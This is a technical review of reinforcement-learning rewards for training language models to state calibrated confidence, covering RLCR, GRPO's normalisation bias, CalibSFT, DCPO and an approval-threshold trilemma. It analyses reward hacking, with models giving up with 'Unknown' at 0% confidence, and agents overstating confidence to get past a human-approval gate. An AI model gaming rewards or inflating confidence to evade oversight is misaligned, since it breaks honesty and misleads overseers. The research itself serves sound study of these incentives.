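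This means that a reward that is already proper can be tested by checking whether a correct answer at 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer at 0% confidence. With Brier weight $k$, the correct answer earns $1-k$ and the wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe up to weight 1, which is the weight RLCR uses. Correctness-only training also passes, but it doesn't encourage honest confidence.

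Damani and colleagues had already proved a narrower version for rewards of the form $\lambda - S$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed bonus and $S$ is any proper loss. The bonus must be at least $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$ for every $p$. The last line of their printed proof drops $\lambda$ and reverses a sign, but the condition is right. For the Brier score this difference is $1-2p$, which is at most 1. For the log score it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough.

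The log score can still work in practice if confidence has a minimum above zero. Tan and colleagues have their models state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which they convert so that the lowest possible value is 1/202. If the log score has a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, a correct answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one, even at that lowest confidence.

### Rewards that models hacked

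To see whether models learn to exploit these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. In their modified HotpotQA, easy questions come with both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither. DeepMath is a set of difficult maths problems, while BigMath covers a wider range. The table shows accuracy.

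| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy | BigMath hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness, Brier weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness, log weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
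| Correctness, log weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |

The results mostly match the theory. Weight 1 and the small log weight left accuracy nearly unchanged. On HotpotQA with weight 2, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where the reward for giving up is greatest. Tan and colleagues report responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The log score reduced accuracy more than the Brier score did, as its higher break-even point would suggest.

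The theory is worse at predicting how far the hacking goes. Under weight 2, the model still answered many HotpotQA questions but gave up on DeepMath completely, even though correctness-only training gave similar overall accuracy on both (42% to 45%). This may be because success is easier to predict on HotpotQA, where the model can detect whether the needed paragraphs are present and give up on only some questions. On DeepMath, accuracy after correctness-only training was 53%, 39% and 42% on the easy, medium and hard problems, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to success. If a model can't predict which problems it will solve, its chance on each is about 45%, which is below the break-even point for weight 2.

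The BigMath result is harder to explain, because accuracy on its hard problems was also well below one half, yet weight 2 did no harm there. The 32% average on those problems might combine some that the model nearly always solves with others that it never solves, and giving up on the second kind would not lower accuracy. Another possible reason is that the model can solve about two thirds of BigMath overall, so most attempts get a good reward and it may never learn to give up. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

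Selective hacking is easy to miss because a model's overall accuracy may still rise if training improves it on easy questions while it gives up on hard ones. Damani and colleagues tried the log score in a toy task where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next one or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The log version always gave the invalid answer, while RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.02. When they trained with the log score on HotpotQA, accuracy was 59.5% and they saw no sign of hacking. They may have missed it, since their test questions all came with both needed paragraphs, and a model gains least by giving up on such questions. However, Tan's smaller model lost most of its accuracy on questions of this kind, so the test set can't explain the whole difference.

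Calling all of this hacking assumes that we want the model to try. If both relevant paragraphs are missing, "Unknown" may be more useful than a guess with 10% confidence. Tan and colleagues show how to discourage weak attempts deliberately by choosing a threshold $t$, then subtracting $f(t)$ from the reward for correct answers and $g(t)$ from the reward for wrong ones. They describe $t$ as the confidence below which abstaining is better than answering. With RLCR's reward, however, an attempt with honest confidence then earns $(p-t)^2$ on average and giving up earns $t^2$, so giving up is better until $p=2t$. A developer who wants the model to abstain below 50% should therefore set $t$ to 25%. Doubling the reward with this threshold gives the weight-2 reward plus a constant 0.125, so the two create the same incentives.

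### Training for accuracy first

Training for accuracy first and for calibration in a second stage might avoid the conflict. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ConfTuner, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Confidence Before Answering*. Their model states its confidence $c$ before it answers, and the target for $c$ is the share $\hat p$ of correct answers among several responses to the same question. The second stage used only the reward $-(c-\hat p)^2$.

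During that stage the confidence reward rose while responses became much shorter. When prompted to find the $x$ that makes the vectors $(2,1)$ and $(x,-1)$ parallel, the model output a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context, although the question contains everything needed to find the answer, −2.

This failure is a little surprising because the target removes most of the incentive to fail. When a model accurately reports a 50% chance of success, its expected loss is 0.25 under the Brier score, but only about 0.016 when the target is the share of correct answers among 16 responses, since that share is usually close to one half. The failure probably happens because real models estimate their chances inaccurately. A model that can't predict whether it will succeed 30% or 70% of the time can eliminate that error by always failing. A reward can therefore encourage failure even when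 accurate confidence would earn nearly the same at every success rate.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by training both goals at once but rewarding them separately. The confidence reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, and a 1-or-0 correctness reward affects only the answer, so the answer tokens get no reward when the model gives up. Damani and colleagues tried a similar fix for their Brier-only training by excluding the reasoning and answer tokens from the update. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

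Separate credit isn't necessary, though. When Li and colleagues applied the sum of both rewards to the whole response, accuracy on maths was 52.8% and calibration error was 0.09, compared with 49.9% and 0.12 for separate credit. Continuing to reward correctness during calibration training prevented the collapse. The main advantage of stating confidence first is speed. The estimate takes about 10 tokens, while RLCR needs about 840 on maths problems because the model has to solve the problem first. But RLCR's later estimate separates right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73.

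### Averaging abstention penalties

There is another way to reach a safe reward, which starts from the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues used to test whether models abstain when they should. In one form of that rule, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. An attempt with success probability $p$ then earns

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

on average, so it is worth answering only if $p$ is at least $t$. For example, a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

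Training with a single threshold teaches a model only whether an answer's chance of being correct is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 50%. When they then made it answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 from training on correctness alone.

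Averaging over many thresholds solves this. Let the model state a confidence $c$, and treat that as an instruction to answer at every threshold up to $c$ and to abstain at every higher one. If threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, the rewards are

$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

The model maximizes its expected score by reporting its true chance of success, $p$. If it overstates its confidence, it answers at thresholds where its expected score is negative, and if it understates its confidence, it abstains at thresholds where its expected score would be positive. Raising $p$ never lowers the expected score from honest reporting, because that score at each threshold $t$ is either zero or $(p-t)/(1-t)$, and neither falls as $p$ rises.

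RLCR is one of these averages. With the weight $w(t)=2(1-t)$, the formulas give $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. Weighting all thresholds equally gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. It penalizes confident errors much more, so a wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a reward of $-3.62$, compared with $-0.98$ under RLCR.

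Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward meeting their conditions is an average of this kind plus a constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones. Apart from these constants, choosing a safe reward therefore means deciding how much weight to give each threshold. In Lee and Lee's comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, a method built on the same abstention framework had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 0.23, about as good as RLCR.

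### Tilting errors up or down

Safe rewards, like other proper scores, differ in how they penalize misstated confidence, and Tan and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum. Correctness-only training is at one end and doesn't penalize any stated confidence. The next rewards weight low thresholds more heavily and penalize overconfidence less than equal underconfidence. RLCR is in the middle, with a penalty of $(c-p)^2$ in either direction. The rewards after RLCR weight high thresholds more heavily and penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and the hybrid is at the far end.

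The first two number columns below are calculated from the formulas, for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct. The third shows how much more reward a correct answer earns than a wrong one when the stated confidence is 10%. The last is the paper's measured accuracy on easy DeepMath problems. A higher k in "Overconfidence-k" or "Underconfidence-k" means a position closer to that end of the spectrum.

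| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Gain from being right at 10% confidence | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 53.1% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.78 | 52.6% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.33 | 53.2% |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 51.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.14 | 49.5% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.11 | 33.1% |

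The trained models generally followed this order. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy most at the overconfident end, and the gap shrank toward the other end. The trend appeared in three models and on several datasets, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted responses.

Being unsure of its own chances does not by itself give a model an incentive to lean in the direction with the smaller penalty, although they explain the trend that way. The expected reward is linear in $p$, so a model equally likely to have a 50% or a 90% chance should still report 70% under every one of these strictly proper rewards. The shape of the reward matters only when the reports are noisy or training stops early. Early stopping could explain much of the result, because language models usually start out overconfident and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes stating 90% only a tenth as much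 as RLCR does in this example. On BigMath, RLCR and the hybrid both gave well-calibrated models, even though the hybrid penalizes overconfidence far more.

The last two columns suggest that a reward that cannot be hacked can still lower accuracy, which the theory of safe rewards leaves out. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar across the spectrum, but on easy DeepMath problems the hybrid lost 20 points compared with correctness-only training. The hybrid never rewards wrong answers, but it gives very little reward for correct answers with low confidence, so a model that has learned to report low confidence on hard problems gains little by getting better at them. The severe penalty for confident errors could also have made training unstable. The hybrid caused no such drop on the other datasets, so this is only a warning sign.

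Sometimes a reward that isn't proper gives better calibration than one that is. Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, starts from RLCR and asks the model for a second number $r$, its confidence in its reasoning. It subtracts $\lambda(c-r)^2$ after a correct answer and $\lambda r^2$ after a wrong one. If both penalties have the same weight $\lambda$, the best confidence to state for the answer is no longer $p$ but

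$$c=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

With $\lambda=1$, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct should get a confidence of 40%. Yet on maths, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower calibration error with this reward than with RLCR (0.18 versus 0.22) and higher accuracy (56.5% versus 54.8%). Lee and Lee attribute the improvement to the model's judgment of its reasoning. But they also found that RLCR left models overconfident, so some of the improvement may come simply from a reward that favours lower confidence.

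## How the training algorithm can spoil a sound reward

A proper reward is highest on average when the model reports its honest confidence. But the training algorithm samples only a few responses, rescales their rewards and updates the model's parameters, and any of these steps can push confidence away from the honest value. The clearest known case comes from one division step in GRPO.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

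*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make a model overconfident even under a strictly proper reward. The models in the study stated the probability of an event, such as a positive result in a lab experiment. All the responses in a group concern the same event, so they share one outcome.

Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening. Half the responses in the group say 70%, the other half say 90%, and the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. If the event happens, they earn −0.09 and −0.01. If it doesn't, they earn −0.49 and −0.81. The responses that say 90% then get these advantages:

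| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, a model that says 90% instead of 70% loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event happens, so training favours 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss equal. Since the event is more likely to happen than not, training then favours 90%. Absolute error creates the same incentive to overstate.

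The general case works the same way. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for stating $c$ if the event happens and $g(c)$ the reward if it doesn't. Across the model's responses, these rewards have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$. If the event has probability $p$, the true advantage of stating $c$ is

$$A(c)=p\,[f(c)-\mu_1]+(1-p)\,[g(c)-\mu_0]$$

Subtracting the group mean gives $\frac{G-1}{G}A(c)$ on average for a group of $G$ responses, which shrinks the update but doesn't change its direction. Dividing as well gives, for large groups, approximately

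$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}[f(c)-\mu_1]+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}[g(c)-\mu_0]$$

The model now trains as if the odds of the event were $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$. When its stated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two standard deviations are equal and there is no bias. In simulations, Bereket and Leskovec found a bias under both the log score and the Brier score once the probabilities concentrate. They expect the same bias under other strictly proper scores but do not prove it.

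For a narrow cluster of reports, the proof is short. Tan and colleagues showed that the slopes of a smooth proper reward are $f'(c)=(1-c)\,s(c)$ and $g'(c)=-c\,s(c)$. If the reports cluster around $m$, then $\sigma_1$ is proportional to $1-m$ and $\sigma_0$ to $m$, so the model trains toward a probability $\tilde p$ with

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}$$

A model that correctly says 70% therefore has a target of about 84%. Once the model says 84%, the target becomes 93%, and the target keeps rising toward 100%. For an event with a chance below 50%, the target falls toward 0% instead.

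### What the division did in practice

Bereket and Leskovec tested this with the log score on two tasks. The table includes PPO and RLOO. RLOO is closely related to GRPO, but it subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. AUROC here measures how well the predicted probabilities separate events that happened from events that didn't.

| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC |
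|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |

In the synthetic task, each of 20 categories of question had its own event rate, and a minimal "model" learned which probability between 1% and 99% to state for each category. GRPO trained it to state 1% wherever the true rate was below one half and 99% wherever it was above. With rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, this should give an ECE of about 0.24, which matches the measured value.

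In the CRISPR task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. The test used genes that the model hadn't seen turned down in training. GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in this run, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where it would end up. A developer who stopped early would therefore see less damage.

Tracking accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because all four algorithms were about equally accurate when a probability above 50% counted as a "yes". Clipping, which limits how far each update can move the model, doesn't seem to be the cause. In the synthetic task, changing the clipping threshold and the number of updates per batch made almost no difference.

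Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. If outcome $k$ has probability $q_k$ and its scores have standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the division shifts the target to

$$\tilde q_k\propto\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The original target survives only if all the standard deviations are equal. If the likelier outcomes have the smaller ones, the forecast becomes too sharp. In other cases the division can flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another, so overconfidence is not the only possible result.

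They also explain why the division can't be harmless. Multiplying every reward for one outcome by ten changes which forecast is best, but the division cancels the factor (ignoring $\epsilon$), so the update stays the same. The same update can't be right for both the original and the scaled rewards, because their best forecasts differ.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters, which searched dated news articles and forecast real events from the prediction market Polymarket. Whether the reward was the Brier score or the log score, the division made both scores progressively worse, while the accuracy of the top forecast stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than discrimination, and the forecasts became too sharp. The predicted harm appeared even though the derivation assumes that every response in a group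 has seen the same evidence, which wasn't true of these searches.

The division is much less of a problem when the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO maximizes the success rate $p$ without the division and, in the limit of large groups, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with it. Both are highest when the model solves every question, so the division only changes which questions get the most weight during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards but did harm when rewards were noisy and close together. Calibration rewards are often noisy and close together, so keeping the division because it worked in maths training can do harm.

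### Confidence in the model's own answers

These experiments used questions about outside events. When a model instead states confidence in its own answers, as in RLCR, a group may contain both right and wrong responses. The algorithm then divides all their rewards by the same standard deviation, so the penalty for a confident error keeps its size relative to the gain from a confident success. The bias should be much weaker in such groups.

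The overconfidence should return when the model gives the same answer every time. Suppose ten questions look alike to the model, and it always gives the same answer to each and gets seven right. The answers in each question's group are then all right or all wrong, as in a group of forecasts about one event, and the division pushes confidence toward 100%. Bereket and Leskovec mention confidence estimation as a possible use of their findings but didn't test it. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both trained without the division, so their good results with proper rewards don't show that standard GRPO is safe.

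### When a model rarely states low confidence

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model samples. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Even wrong answers mostly had high stated confidence.

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating confidence $c_i$, and $u_i$ its expected reward. If $J$ is the average reward over all the confidences the model might state, the gradient for the logit $\eta_i$ (the raw score that determines $\pi_i$) is

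$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

A confidence level that the model rarely states gets only a small update, even if it would earn a much better reward. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 98 cases out of 100 and 50% in the other two. With the Brier score, the gradient toward 50% is about 0.003. If the model stated each level equally often, the gradient would be 0.04, about 13 times as large. In 85% of groups of eight responses, none would state 50%, so there would be nothing to compare 90% with.

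This slows learning but doesn't change the best report, so enough training should fix it. Wang and colleagues argue that real training runs end too soon, partly because models' outputs tend to become less varied during reinforcement learning.

After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on the MinervaMath maths problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. During training with RLCR and two other calibration methods, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Training seems to have lowered the models' confidence in general without teaching them which answers were more likely to be wrong.

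RLCR looks better in the final tests than in the training curves. Averaged over eight maths sets, AUROC was 0.72 for the starting model and 0.82 after RLCR, although on MinervaMath it only rose from 0.61 to 0.62. One reason for the mismatch may be that, during training, Wang and colleagues filtered out every group whose eight responses were all right or all wrong. This removes the easiest and hardest questions, where right and wrong answers are simplest to tell apart. If the training curves come from the remaining groups, they would make discrimination look worse than it is.

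### Widening the range first

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each with a target, the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a question in 60% of attempts, its correct responses got a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. These targets average 0.6 over all 50 responses, which matches the success rate, and they teach the model to state higher confidence in correct responses than in wrong ones.

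They then drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values, from low to high, so that the model would practise the whole range. Every example trained the confidence tokens, but only correct responses trained the reasoning and the answer, because otherwise the model would have learned to imitate its mistakes. These are the averages over the eight maths sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
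| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 |

CalibSFT lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC for all five calibration methods tested. On MinervaMath, it cut RLCR's ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. But CalibSFT draws equally from all confidence targets, so the model sees far more low-confidence examples than it would on easy questions. On GSM8K, where the model is right about 95% of the time, CalibSFT alone raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.31, and RLCR then brought it back to 0.03. Reinforcement learning corrected the bad starting distribution in this case, perhaps because the model now sampled a wide enough range of confidences.

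The wider range may not explain the whole improvement. CalibSFT also trains the model directly on how often it solves each kind of question, using 1.8 million sampled responses. Wang and colleagues report that balancing the targets broadened the range but left calibration about the same, which suggests that accurate targets matter a good deal by themselves. Before CalibSFT, the eight responses to a question already contained about five distinct confidence values, so the problem may have been that the values were all high rather than too similar.

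The filter is another possible cause. It removed questions that the model never solves from reinforcement learning, and those questions teach a model to state very low confidence. CalibSFT included them. The filter can't be the full explanation, because C3RL, one of the five methods, trained without it, and C3RL's ECE still fell from 0.28 to 0.14 when CalibSFT came first.

Wang and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could contribute to overconfidence. In their proof, they treat the standard deviation as fixed, although it varies from group to group. The division is probably not the main cause of overconfidence in the RLCR runs, because the filter happened to remove groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect, where the division does the most harm. C3RL had no such protection, and it had the highest ECE of the five methods before CalibSFT. But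 C3RL also used a different reward and a coarser confidence scale, so only a run without the division could show whether the division contributed.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues propose a more basic problem. They argue that for an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy partly opposes the update that improves calibration, so training on a reward that combines the two goals involves a trade-off between them.

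For a single question, let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be its confidence. Write $a$ for the average of $R$ (the accuracy) and $C$ for the average of $\phi$. The calibration loss $\ell(C,a)$ measures the gap between them, for example as $(C-a)^2$. The proposition has two main assumptions:

- The model is overconfident, so $C>a$.
- Confidence is informative, so correct responses tend to have higher confidence and $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)>0$.

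Ma and colleagues then take the inner product of the two update directions, using a standard measure of distance between distributions (the Fisher metric), and get

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)<0$$

Intuitively, training for accuracy makes correct responses more likely. Those responses are also more confident, so average confidence rises, even though an overconfident model's confidence should fall.

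This argument has a gap, because accuracy rises too. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to the half of its responses that are right and 0.8 to the half that are wrong. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 85%. If training raises accuracy to 60%, average confidence rises to 86%, but the difference between them shrinks from 35 points to 26. The proof doesn't account for this because it differentiates the loss only through $C$ and treats $a$ as fixed, even though the other update raises $a$.

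With the squared loss, letting $a$ vary changes the inner product to

$$2\,(C-a)\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(R)=a(1-a)$, and the covariance is $a(1-a)$ times the difference in average confidence between correct and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so the expression is never negative. Under the proposition's own assumptions, a small step toward higher accuracy therefore never makes this calibration loss worse.

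The proposition doesn't apply to RLCR's reward either, because RLCR scores each response against that response's own outcome. At 90% confidence, the Brier term gives a correct response −0.01 and a wrong one −0.81, so it favours correct answers, as the accuracy term does.

Calibration rewards conflict with accuracy when the calibration target is a fixed number, such as the group's success rate, and the reward trains the answer as well as the stated confidence. In an overconfident group, responses with lower confidence are closer to the target and receive a higher reward. If confidence is informative about correctness, these responses are more often wrong, so training makes wrong answers more likely.

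### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids this by giving the answer tokens and the confidence tokens separate rewards, as Li and colleagues did with the model that states its confidence before answering. DCPO's confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of the group's success rate and the response's own correctness. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five sets of maths problems, with ECE for stated confidence:

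| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with one combined reward | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's ECE is far below the starting model's but only slightly below RLCR's, so its main advantage over RLCR here is accuracy. Ma and colleagues compare RLCR, which got 56.5%, with a model trained only for correctness, which got 60.4% when it wasn't asked for its confidence. Asking that model for its confidence lowered its accuracy by three points, to within one point of RLCR's. About three quarters of the original gap also comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each.

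Still, the drop in accuracy doesn't look like pure chance. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training on all five maths sets, by 4.5 points on average, while DCPO matched correctness-only training. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% after correctness-only training, 26.7% after RLCR and 31.4% after DCPO.

Other groups, including Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, mostly don't find this loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues provide the closest comparison, because they also trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the DeepScaleR collection. In their runs, RLCR was slightly more accurate than correctness-only training (65.3% against 64.2%). DCPO reached 64.7%, with a somewhat lower ECE than RLCR (0.12 against 0.14) but worse discrimination (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.82). Li and colleagues got higher accuracy from one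 combined reward than from separate ones.

If the conflict were unavoidable, it should have appeared in all of these experiments. The losses more likely depend on details of the training, such as the length limit, which was 3,000 tokens for Ma and colleagues and 8,192 for Wang and colleagues. Noise could also contribute, since Ma and colleagues observed that update sizes fluctuated more when the confidence target was the correctness of a single response than when it included the group's success rate. The theorem isn't a good reason to think separate rewards are necessary, though they may be a sensible precaution.

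### An improper score in the remedy

DCPO's confidence reward is itself flawed because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper score on single outcomes, as Tan and colleagues also point out about this method. Averaging the group's success rate into the target only partly fixes this. If a model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, it should report 0.70. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. Squared error would be lowest at the mean of these targets, 0.70, but absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 0.85 because most responses are right. The model therefore earns the most reward by reporting confidence 15 points too high. Ma and colleagues prove that honest confidence is optimal for separate rewards, but they assume a strictly proper score, so the proof doesn't cover the reward they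 used.

The flaw did less damage in practice than one might expect. A version of DCPO that used only single outcomes still had an ECE of 0.138. Training lasted only about 120 steps, so its confidence may have stayed well short of the 0s and 1s that absolute error favours. Its confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, and the better a model does this, the less harm comes from reporting confidence near 0 or 1.

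RLCR, which uses a proper score, pushed stated confidence toward extreme values, while DCPO spread it more evenly. The scores alone would suggest the opposite. GRPO's division might explain the extremes if Ma and colleagues kept it when they trained RLCR, as they did for DCPO.

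## When a higher stated confidence also wins approval

Under a proper score, reporting confidence honestly is the best strategy only if the stated confidence affects no other reward. Suppose a coding agent states its confidence in each change it proposes. If the confidence is at least 80%, the software applies the change at once. Otherwise, a human has to approve it. If training rewards the agent for finished work as well as for accurate confidence, stating a higher confidence increases the first reward, even when that confidence is inaccurate.

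### Two payoffs on one number

Let $p$ be the chance that a change is correct, $c$ the stated confidence and $k$ the weight on the Brier score. Suppose first that the second payoff rises in a straight line with the report, as it might if users rate confident replies slightly higher. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on $c$, the expected reward is

$$-k(c-p)^2+bc$$

Its derivative, $-2k(c-p)+b$, is zero at

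$$c=p+\frac{b}{2k}$$

With $k=1$ and $b=0.04$, the best report is two percentage points too high. Anyone who knows $b$ and $k$ can subtract the two points to recover the true value, unless it is above 98%, in which case the best report is always 100%.

An approval threshold has a different effect. Let approval be worth $b$, and let the model get it whenever $c$ is at least $t$. If $p$ is below $t$, the model can report $p$ and go without approval, or report exactly $t$ and lose $k(t-p)^2$ in accuracy. Overstating pays when

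$$k(t-p)^2<b,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>t-\sqrt{b/k}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a calibration weight of 1 and approval worth 0.04, the cutoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The best report is then 80% whenever the true probability is from 60% to 80%.

| True probability | Reward for honesty | Reward for stating 80% | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | −0.0225 | 55% |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 60% or 80% |
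| 65% | 0 | 0.0175 | 80% |
| 75% | 0 | 0.0375 | 80% |
| 85% | 0.04 | 0.0375 | 85% |

The threshold moves some reports by up to 20 points, ten times as far as the linear payoff did with the same $b$. Making approval less valuable shrinks the range of overstated confidences only slowly, because the range depends on the square root of approval's value. If approval is worth 0.01 instead of 0.04, the model still overstates every confidence between 70% and 80%.

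This would barely change ordinary calibration measures. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a fifth of all answers move to a stated confidence of 80% although only 70% of them are right, which gives an ECE of 0.02. But the software now approves 40% of the answers instead of 20%, and the accuracy of approved answers falls from 90% to 80%.

Any smooth, strictly proper score has the same problem. The expected score is flat at the honest report, so even a slight slope in the second payoff there moves the best report. Honesty remains best for every $p$ only if the second payoff has no slope anywhere, so that it doesn't depend on the report.

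This argument assumes that approval is worth the same whether or not the change works. If approval is worth 0.04 only when the change succeeds, its expected value is $0.04p$, and the model overstates only from 64% upward. If a failed change also loses 0.16, the expected value is $0.04p-0.16(1-p)$, which is zero at 80% and negative below it. The model then no longer gains from approval that its overseer would want to refuse, so honesty is best again. This is the abstention rule from Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 80%, where the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one. So a gate distorts confidence only when the model gains from approvals that the overseer wouldn't want to give.

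### The trilemma

The main theorem in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) is that no model can fully achieve three goals at once if, on some tasks, the most rewarding action's chance of success is below the approval threshold. The goals are choosing the most rewarding action (helpfulness), stating its true chance of success (calibration), and always getting permission to act (autonomy).

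The proof uses a task where the best action has a 70% chance of success and the threshold is 80%. A model that is both helpful and calibrated chooses that action and reports 70%, so the gate blocks it. The model can still meet any two of the goals. It can report honestly and wait for a human, overstate its confidence and go ahead, or choose a safer, less useful action that honestly clears 80%.

This impossibility has little to do with incentives, since it essentially restates the assumption that the gate blocks some honest reports. The incentive problem is in the lemma behind the 60% cutoff. That lemma assumes that the model acts as if it knew its chance of success, that the overseer doesn't know that chance, and that the overseer fixes the gate in advance. The task reward in this formal model is also never negative, which rules out the penalty for failure that restored honesty above.

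The theorem also requires a stronger kind of calibration than usual, in which the stated confidence equals the true probability on every task. A model that is right 85% of the time overall could state 85% on every task, pass the gate every time and still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that stating the same confidence on every task is useless for deciding which actions to allow.

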